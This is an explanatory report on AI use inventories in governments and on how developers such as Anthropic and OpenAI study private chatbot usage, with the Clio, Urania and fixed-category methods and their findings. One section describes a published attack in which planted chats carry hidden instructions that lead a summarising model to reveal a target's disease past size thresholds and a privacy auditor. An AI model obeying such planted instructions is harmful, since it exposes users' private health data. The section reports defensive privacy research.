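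Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this test may confuse some officials and serve as a loophole for others. AI systems often inform a person who then makes the decision, and it can be very hard to tell whether the AI's output or the person's judgement was the principal basis for it. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

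FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found a pilot missing from the agency's AI inventory. The SBA was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers said it wasn't, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The disagreement is about what a flag does. If an official investigates each flagged loan from scratch, the managers can argue that the official makes the decision. But the flag determines which borrowers are investigated, and an investigation is itself a serious consequence for a small business. The inspector general's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. The SBA has agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but it may not accept that label for this one.

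The test also matters in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A tool that summarises applications could therefore influence who gets an interview without triggering the extra questions.

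### When every field is full

In its first audit, GAO found several kinds of error in Homeland Security's AI inventory. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the department's new inventory contained the required information. This is an improvement, but GAO checked whether the information was there, not how well the systems work.

One entry describes Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE uses to check people's faces, fingerprints and identity documents against government systems. Asked whether it monitors the tool for harm to privacy and civil rights, the agency answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to systems that another agency operates. Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in the online journal *Just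 Security* that the inventory does not give the public enough detail to judge the risks of particular systems.

Their criticism is compatible with GAO's finding. OMB's form uses multiple-choice questions for most safeguards, so an agency can complete it truthfully without presenting evidence.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax looked for the evidence behind such answers at the IRS. Only one of five cases had documents describing how staff had tested the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said their teams had done the checks but had not prioritized writing them down. The sample is small, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But after the staff departures of 2025, an agency that relies on its staff's memory may soon be unable to show that the tests were done.

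### Other governments

Other countries' lists have similar gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations what AI they used or were trying out, and they named 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only about 5% were in the public algorithm register, though registration was not yet legally required. The organisations could name the systems when asked, so a lack of knowledge can't be the reason for most of the gap in the register.

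Britain made its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register held 33 records in January 2025. An earlier survey by the National Audit Office found that more than a third of the government bodies that responded were using AI.

A 2023 California law ordered an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The state's technology department asked nearly 200 state bodies to report theirs. None reported any, though the news site CalMatters pointed out that the prison system scores inmates on their risk of reoffending. The law covers systems that merely "assist" human decisions, so its definition is much like the broader test that Friedler prefers. A better definition may therefore not help much when the bodies reporting their systems would also have to deal with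 the consequences of reporting them.

### One licence, thousands of uses

Most of the examples so far are systems that an agency built or bought for one job. Chatbots are harder to list because an agency can buy one without deciding what it is for.

OMB accepts that agencies can't report every use of off-the-shelf AI individually. Its guidance lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once for the whole organisation, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting incoming email and searching the agency's own information. For these, the agency certifies on a form that the use exists. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) was somewhat more demanding, requiring agencies to submit metrics on the uses they did not list individually.

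Nearly all the items on the list of 20 describe a task without giving its purpose. In the inventory, the line "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" covers both an official who condenses a consultant's study of office parking and one who condenses the medical evidence in a disability claim, where a missing sentence could lead to someone losing their income.

As a safeguard, OMB still requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, but someone has to notice the use first. When an agency buys a system to score disability claims, officials have several chances to ask whether it is high-impact during the purchase and project approval. A new use of a chatbot starts when an employee types a request, with no purchase or approval. The employee may never have heard of the inventory. One who has could honestly say that the chatbot's summary only helped with the decision and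 was not its principal basis.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in 2026 that over three quarters of the major agencies had reported deploying at least one leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. According to GAO, the General Services Administration reported in August 2025 that it had agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for use across the government. If one in a hundred of 10,000 employees found a use for a chatbot that no colleague had thought of, the chatbot's single inventory entry would cover 100 additional use cases, not far short of the IRS's entire inventory.

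In 2026, alongside their inventories for 2025, some agencies published a separate list of their commercial AI products for the first time. According to FedScoop, these lists often include chatbots and the AI features of Adobe software and iPhones. They show which products an agency has bought, but not how its staff use them.

OMB's shortcut is understandable. If agencies had to describe every summary and draft, the paperwork would take longer than the work itself, and readers would have to find Mobile Fortify among thousands of entries about meeting notes. But the shortcut leaves more uses out of the inventories as staff move more of their work to general-purpose tools. A narrower rule might work better, such as asking staff to report whenever they use a chatbot's output in a decision about a particular person, though it would still depend on busy people reporting their own use.

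An agency could also study the messages its staff type into a chatbot, if it keeps them. It may not have to. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, though a record may arise later, for instance if staff rely on the output in making a decision. This advice covers only archiving, and other rules may require an agency to keep its messages. An agency that has deleted them can't study them later to find out what staff used the chatbot for.

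### What this means for developers

Unlike developers, agencies can order their staff to answer, have a legal duty to ask, and have outside auditors who check the result. Even so, the IRS failed to list tools that its own investigators were using. A developer that surveyed its customers would probably get worse answers, because customers would have less reason to reply and some would not know which model their software runs on. The answers would also be inconsistent, since each customer would decide for itself what counts as AI and where one use ends and the next begins.

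Unlike these agencies, developers can consult message logs. The IRS's list suffered when the people who maintained it left, but a developer's messages stay on its server when employees leave. For the traffic it is allowed to analyse, a developer doesn't have to rely on customers to remember or admit a use, and it can sort all of that traffic by one set of definitions. If it changes the definitions, it can re-sort last year's messages, provided it has kept them, and compare the years fairly. NASA's counts of 390, 33, 18 and 425 can't be made comparable this way, because nobody applied the same rule each year.

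When an agency licenses a chatbot, the company that runs the model may even be better placed than the agency to list how it is used, because every request passes through the company's machines while the agency has one line in a spreadsheet. But the contract may bar the company's staff from reading the requests, and government contracts are likely to be strict. As with the clinic's scheduling product, the requests also wouldn't show what agency staff did with the answers, which a good inventory entry would record.

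Some of the agencies' failures also have little to do with general-purpose models. Many entries describe specialised programs, such as the one the Department of Commerce uses to count seabirds in drone photographs, and the developers of these programs usually know well what they are for. The audits are most relevant to developers of general-purpose models where staff or vendors can add new uses without telling anyone. The logs are the most promising evidence of those uses, but they consist largely of other people's private messages.

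## How developers analyse private conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so a developer that studies its logs has to protect their privacy. Having staff read the messages would expose users, and the staff would never finish, because users send millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) adds that some messages would distress the staff reading them, and that competitors could learn from whatever the developer published about its customers.

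Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to get around these problems. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group. OpenAI also uses language models to read ChatGPT messages, but those models choose from categories that researchers wrote beforehand.

### Clio, step by step

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and records several "facets", or attributes, of each, such as its length, its language or the user's request. Ordinary software can count the messages. To identify the request, a small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. The model is told to leave out contact details and all proper nouns, including names and places.

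Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One user asks for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model's summary describes a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing. "Video" has already become "digital", though the change hardly matters here.

Another model then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the numbers can be treated as positions in a space where related requests are near each other. An algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Every summary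 ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

Analysts choose *k*, which can be in the many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because people running coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

Clio discards any cluster that falls below its aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The model then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to omit private information.

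Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy above them. It groups clusters with similar names into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best one and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats these steps until a few dozen top-level categories remain. The request for a marketing caption is in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", under a top-level category for digital marketing.

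Finally, a model acting as a privacy auditor rates each cluster's description from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody). Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2. Anthropic accepts a rating of 3, which means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in model fees at 2024 prices. At that price, computing costs don't justify a developer publishing nothing about how people use its models.

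### How accurately Clio sorts conversations

To test Clio, Anthropic needed conversations whose topics it already knew, so it had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages, spread over 20 topics. Clio grouped them into small clusters without help and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%.

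Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries. Half came from a random sample and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

A few people did read a few conversations, although Anthropic tells users on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. That statement describes Clio's ordinary use in research. A small number of authorised staff can still open conversations for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules or auditing its safety tools.

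The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy on real conversations. The conversations that Claude wrote for the test presumably stick to their topic better than real ones do, and Clio had the 20 correct topics to choose from. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster. Similarly, the most common fault the reviewers found in 2024 was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, though they tended to keep a harmful one.

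The accuracy figures also apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Clio can be used to assess whether the user seemed frustrated or whether Claude was too agreeable, but the 2024 tests did not cover these judgements.

### Uses that nobody had thought to ask about

Because Clio has no list of expected uses, it can find ones that its operators never considered. Its clusters included dream interpretation, traffic flow modelling and having Claude run tabletop role-playing games as the Dungeon Master, a use that few officials drafting a form would have thought to list.

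The same openness helped Anthropic find abuse. One large cluster consisted of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and banned them. In some schemes of this kind, the accounts varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search, but Clio grouped the requests by meaning.

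Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected unforeseen uses. In October 2024, it released a model that could operate a computer's desktop, and it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this to look for misuse that its tests had missed. Before the US elections that year, it did the same with conversations about politics and voting. Most were harmless, but staff removed some accounts, mainly for generating campaign material.

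Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers. It had a model score how worrying each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in that cluster. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

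For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. The published research therefore comes from a version of Clio that is less suited to catching unusual misuse.

### Tests of the privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues used the automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations to measure how much private information remained after each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries. Nearly all of Clio's cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored 3 or below.

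This test depends on the auditor, so Anthropic also tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained private information. It classified 98% correctly. But Anthropic had made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The result shows that the auditor notices that sort of leak, but it is weaker evidence that the auditor notices subtler ones.

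In 2026, Anthropic gave results from Clio to three outside research groups and to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify a user. The privacy researchers failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

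In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio to test an attack on it. They invented 100 medical conversations as targets and mixed them with 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn the disease.

When the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker sends 49 chats that mention the same age, gender and symptom. If the target's conversation joins them, Clio describes the cluster. Otherwise, the cluster disappears. Instructions hidden in the 49 chats tell the model that writes the description to include the disease. The threshold fails because it counts accounts, and one person can open many.

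With Claude models running the copy, the attacker learned the disease of 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known facts alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found a clear match, did so for 17% of the targets and was right every time. It still succeeded for 2% of targets in a set of 100,000 conversations when the attacker knew five symptoms. Across four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters. The automated auditor flagged none of these clusters and gave more than half of them its top score.

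Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks the effort would far exceed the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the study's timing or purpose. Random sampling would have to select enough of those chats from an enormous volume of traffic, and the result would have to get past a human reviewer. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send conversations on that scale, and that an outside researcher or an acquaintance could know a study's design in advance. The practical danger looks small for now. The auditor's failure is more troubling, because Clio's design relies on the auditor to catch whatever the earlier steps miss.

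### OpenAI's fixed categories

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a sample of ChatGPT messages with what they call a privacy-preserving automated pipeline. A tool called Privacy Filter first removes identifying details, and five language-model classifiers then label each message. One labels whether the message is about work, and another whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something. The most detailed classifier has 333 categories, mostly taken from a US government list of work activities.

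Each classifier is a language model with a written definition of its categories. It labels one message at a time, using up to ten earlier messages as context, because a message like "make it shorter" means little by itself. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers read no user messages.

Because the researchers did not read the private messages, they checked the classifiers by comparing their labels with those of human annotators on public conversations from WildChat. A critical newsletter, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that they used 149 conversations and that the annotators often disagreed with each other. If that number is right, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and the sample would be too small to include a main example of each of the 333 categories. The disagreement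 also limits how closely a classifier can match the annotators, since it cannot agree with two people who disagree about whether a student's essay counts as work.

WildChat's users may also not resemble ChatGPT's. Anthropic had its outside partners test their questions on WildChat before running them on Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. OpenAI's classifiers could have the same problem.

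To compare messages with users' jobs and education, the team used a data clean room, a secure environment in which analysts can combine datasets without seeing individual records. Only aggregated results for groups of at least 100 users could leave the clean room, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Fixed categories also help with privacy. A model that can only pick a label cannot write a patient's name into a published description. Annamalai and colleagues agree that their hidden instructions would achieve much less against OpenAI's system. But they think a rare combination of labels might single someone out, and that an attacker could use extra accounts to push a small group past the 100-user minimum.

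### Discovered categories and fixed ones

Clio's open categories are unreliable for measuring how common a topic is. Two runs on the same conversations give different clusters, and a small change in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic in two. If a cluster about tax returns has shrunk by a third since last year, people may be asking less about tax, or the algorithm may have put some of those conversations in other clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open clusters to see what each category contains.

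A fixed list of categories lets developers compare results from year to year, and outsiders who have the definitions can try them on other data. But it can't identify a new use that nobody wrote a category for. If separated parents started asking chatbots to settle arguments about who has the children at Christmas, a classifier would put their messages under an existing label, perhaps practical advice, and the count for that label would rise a little without anybody knowing why.

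A developer can combine Clio with a fixed list by running Clio to find new uses and then adding them to the list. But a vague question on the list will still be vague, and both methods can produce errors by forcing the model to make a judgement. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude will always give one, and might answer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit.

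This problem is worst for questions about harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Clio's instructions add to this because they slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from its partners at the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading clusters. It might not have noticed a less obvious mistake, because nobody reads the conversations behind the clusters.

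### The case for a mathematical guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), a team at Google Research, object in *URANIA* that Clio's privacy protection is heuristic, meaning that it may work well in practice but nobody can prove that it will. It depends on a language model following an instruction to leave out names, and a future model may follow it less reliably. The auditor is also a language model that relies on instructions. Tamkin and colleagues had already conceded that formal guarantees are hard to apply to a system that writes free text.

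The formal guarantee that Liu and colleagues wanted is differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. Let *M* be an analysis with some randomness in it, and let *E* be any set of results it might produce. The analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

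Here ε (epsilon) limits how far one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Suppose a finding would have a 10% chance of appearing without your conversation. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including your conversation can raise that chance to at most about 11%. With ε = 1, it could reach about 27%. A smaller ε gives more privacy because someone who sees the result learns less about whether your conversation was included.

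The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise to it. One conversation changes the count by one, so noise that is typically larger than one hides that change. Liu and colleagues add a random number *z*, which can be negative, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). Small changes are the most likely, and a smaller ε makes large ones more common.

Their system, Urania, resembles Clio but adds noise at every point where conversations influence the output:

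- It finds the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise, so that no single conversation can move them much.
- It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
- For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania counts the keywords with more noise.
- Another model writes a description from the commonest keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

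Calculations on results that are already differentially private can't weaken the guarantee, so it holds whatever the last model outputs. However, the ε values of the separate steps add up.

The team compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows what share of the copy's topics Urania also found at different noise levels.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics also found |
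|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to 300 at the "high" setting. The descriptions also lost detail, even at moderate settings. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The team's language model judge preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because broad descriptions are hard to fault. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would have noticed the missing detail.

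The settings that kept most of the topics also give a very weak privacy guarantee. Measuring the cluster sizes and building the keyword list each add 1 to ε, which brings the total to 17 for the "very low privacy" setting. With an ε of 17, one conversation could make a result up to about 24 million (e^17) times as likely, so the setting guarantees almost no protection. Even the "high privacy" setting, with a total ε of 5, allows a factor of about 148.

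Noise can help more than these worst-case limits suggest. When Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack against Urania with an ε of 25, the cautious attacker was right 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100% against Clio. But the guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who has had dozens of them and probably has the most to hide.

### Three groups in one sample

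Suppose a developer samples a million conversations, each from a different person, and finds 5,000 about writing job applications, 300 in which people want medical test results explained, and 40 in which hospital staff ask which emergency patient to see first. The developer publishes only groups of at least 100 and adds random noise to the counts with an ε of 0.1, which changes a count by 30 or less about 95% of the time.

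| Use | True count | Count after noise, usually | Possible error | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 | 0.6% | Yes |
| Medical test results | 300 | 270 to 330 | 10% | Yes |
| Emergency patients | 40 | 10 to 70 | 75% | No |

The noise barely affects the largest group. It would have to add 60 or more to the smallest group's count for that group to reach the minimum, which happens about once in 770 attempts. Without the minimum, readers would learn only that the smallest group's count was probably between 10 and 70.

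Less noise would fix the last problem. With an ε of 1, which Urania used for cluster sizes, the count would usually come out between 37 and 43, and only the minimum would prevent its publication. If the list of categories is fixed in advance, the developer could in principle drop the minimum and rely on the noise, because each category appears on the list whether or not anybody uses it. But when the categories are discovered from the conversations, a category's existence reveals that somebody used the model that way, so even a differentially private system needs a cut-off.

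Of the three uses, only the sorting of emergency patients is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and it is also the one that the minimum size removes. A minimum size removes rare uses whether or not they are dangerous, and many of the uses that worry regulators are rare.

The 40 conversations might not leave a visible gap, either. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so it could add these to the 300 about test results, and readers would see 340 conversations under a name that describes most of them. OpenAI's method would count the 40, probably under a broad heading such as health. In both cases the total would be right, but nobody outside the company would know that hospitals were using the model this way.

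Stricter privacy thresholds remove more categories. If the developer raised its minimum to 500 conversations, the test results would be removed too. They would also fail a 100-user minimum if the 300 conversations came from only 60 people. Sometimes a reader can work out a missing number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. This works only when the reader already knows the name of the missing category.

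A developer can publish a rare use without lowering the minimum by searching a larger sample for it. For example, a regulator that suspected hospitals of using the model for emergency patients could ask the developer to search ten million conversations for that use. The sample would contain about 400 cases, enough to meet the minimum, and the analysis would cost around $5,000 at the 2024 prices for Clio. Anthropic did something similar before the 2024 elections, when it had Claude pick out the political conversations first. But this method only works for uses that somebody already suspects, and the purpose of open categories is to find unexpected ones.

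Even a well-chosen question is useful only when there are many cases to analyse, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse.

### The traffic that stays out

Both companies' published studies cover individual customers. Anthropic's 2024 analysis used conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers. The three outside studies in 2026 did the same. One of them, a study of the programming tool Claude Code, included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's study covers only consumer plans.

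Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic when it investigates abuse, but it restricts the results to authorised staff and excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A federal employee who summarises disability claims in an agency's licensed chatbot would therefore not appear in either company's published figures. Patients whose messages pass through a clinic's scheduling software would also be missing, unless they had their own chatbot accounts.

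OpenAI and Anthropic count different things. OpenAI reports shares of messages, so a conversation in which someone sends 100 messages to plan a holiday counts 100 times. Anthropic's main 2024 analysis sampled whole conversations, so the same conversation would count once. For its comparison of languages, Anthropic sampled Claude's replies and then kept one per conversation, which makes longer conversations more likely to be selected. A use that takes many messages, such as programming, could therefore look much bigger in one study than in another even if people used both services in the same way.

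## What developers' usage studies have found

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have each published large studies of how people use their AI products. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT in 2025, and OpenAI has since turned their work into a regular data series called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has data up to September 2026. Anthropic's series, the Economic Index, began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched conversations with Claude to the tasks that make up people's jobs. Anthropic (2026) published later editions in March and June 2026. Both companies now also publish some figures about business customers.

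*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot built into Microsoft's office software. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) combined conversations from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a chatbot version of Google Search) and unpaid use of the Gemini API.

| Study | Sample | Period | Products covered | Left out |
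|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million conversations | To mid-2025 | ChatGPT consumer plans | Business and API customers |
| OpenAI, Signals | Sample of messages | July 2024 to September 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Business and education plans, the Codex agent, declared under-18s, users who opted out of training |
| Handa and colleagues | 1 million conversations for the main analysis | December 2024 to January 2025 | Claude Free and Pro | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
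| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 million conversations | 5 to 12 February 2026 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API, including Claude Code | Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| Counts and colleagues | 105,000 conversations, plus 175,274 single prompts | February 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | AI features inside documents and email, schools and universities, data that must stay in the EU |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million interactions | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid API | Paid API, Google's office software, Translate, the coding tool Antigravity |

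### Work and everything else

Most use of consumer chatbots is unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. On Google's products, 14% of conversations outside the API were about work. Anthropic classed 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves about 46% for work if every conversation fell into one of its three classes. By contrast, Microsoft estimates that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work.

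The models behind these products have broadly similar abilities, so the gap between 14% and 89% probably comes mostly from who the customers are and where they find the product. An office worker opens Copilot next to a spreadsheet on a company computer. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg is more likely to use AI Mode.

Nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations fell into three categories, which OpenAI calls "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing". It is hard to judge risk from these categories, because advice on stretching before a run and advice on combining two medicines could both count as practical guidance.

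According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. Messages about images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

Google's team sorted non-work conversations using the American Time Use Survey, a US government survey of how people spend their day. The conversations touched on activities that fill about 98% of Americans' waking time, though almost any broad activity will come up at least occasionally in nearly 15 million interactions. It is more informative that conversations about government services and civic duties were almost 20 times as common as the time people spend on them would suggest. The sample period included the US tax deadline, which may have inflated this figure.

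In Copilot Chat, almost 60% of prompts were for looking up information or improving existing text. Editing alone made up nearly a quarter, while only a little over 2% were small talk or entertainment. About a third of the information people looked for was about their own company, and a consumer chatbot usually can't access such information.

### How much of it is programming?

Programming is a useful test of whether the studies agree, because it's easier to recognise than most uses and all four companies have an interest in it. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a "relatively small" share of ChatGPT use, whereas Anthropic calls coding the most common use of its platforms. The table lists the most comparable published figures, including figures for business customers from OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* and figures from Anthropic's June report (2026), which are based on classifying what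 each conversation produced.

| Product | Period | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | To mid-2025 | Work messages that ask for technical help | 10% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | February 2026 | Prompts that ask for programming help | Under 8% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations matched to computer and mathematical jobs | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversations that mainly produce code or technical work | About 17% |
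| Agents at OpenAI's business customers | 2026 | Messages about coding or about operating systems and agents | Nearly 75% |

Microsoft's team reported the 10% for ChatGPT in a comparison with its own product. Only about 27% of ChatGPT messages concerned work at the time, so technical help at work made up less than 3% of all messages. The Copilot figure is an upper limit because Counts and colleagues found that programming made up 16% of prompts from people in research and data analysis, more than double the average, so the average must be below 8%.

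Part of the spread comes from differences among users. When Microsoft grouped users by job title, programming made up 20% of prompts from software and IT staff but only 1% of those from lawyers and healthcare workers. The share was 9.4% in manufacturing and 5.3% in consulting, two of the three industries compared. Two companies using the same assistant could therefore report very different programming shares just because one employs more engineers. Claude's customers seem to include an unusual number of programmers. About 30% of respondents to a 2026 Anthropic survey worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, although heavy Claude users were more likely to be sampled.

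The products a study excludes matter as much, because programmers have been moving from chatbots to specialised tools. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% as a share of its API traffic, which includes Claude Code's requests, and fell by 18% as a share of Claude.ai. Programming also fell as a share of Copilot prompts in the summer of 2025. Microsoft suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that people had moved to tools inside their code editors. OpenAI warns that Signals probably understates technical use because it leaves out Codex, its coding agent. A low share of programming in a company's chatbot can therefore result from the success of its coding tool.

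The categories differ too. "Computer and mathematical" jobs include systems administrators and statisticians as well as programmers. When Microsoft's researchers matched their categories to OpenAI's, they put analyzing Excel data under "technical help". Even for Copilot alone, the measured share of programming depends on the categories used. Programming help made up 5% to 10% of prompts in each of the three industries, but when the team sorted conversations by an official list of work activities, only about 2% of what users wanted to do counted as programming.

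Anthropic's two figures show the same effect. In February, 35% of Claude.ai conversations were technical when classified by occupation. A few months later, about a sixth of conversations in chat and in Cowork (a product in which Claude works through longer tasks on its own) were technical when classified by output. Some of that drop may be real, since coding was moving elsewhere, but the method of classification also matters. When someone asks why a program crashes and gets an answer, the conversation is about a programmer's task but produces an explanation rather than code.

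Finally, the studies differ in the unit they count. Microsoft picks one random prompt from each conversation, so every conversation has the same weight, as in Anthropic's studies. OpenAI's consumer studies count messages. For business customers, OpenAI also counts tokens. It reports that Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that Codex and ChatGPT generated for those customers in June 2026.

The same usage can look very different when measured in tokens instead of conversations. Anthropic found that work conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. If a company's staff have 90 typical conversations that end in explanations and 10 typical ones that build apps, the explanations use 18 times the median conversation's tokens and the apps use 30 times. Apps are then 10% of the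 conversations but about 63% of the tokens. OpenAI's 64% is similarly compatible with Codex handling a small minority of requests.

None of these figures is wrong, and tokens are the better measure for estimating how much electricity programming uses. But subtracting one company's share from another's doesn't measure a difference in how people use AI.

### Matching conversations to jobs

All four companies have used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, to give their categories a common basis. The database describes more than 900 occupations, largely to help people find suitable jobs. It lists nearly 20,000 individual tasks and groups them under broader headings, including 332 "intermediate" work activities, such as editing written materials, and 37 "generalized" ones, such as getting information.

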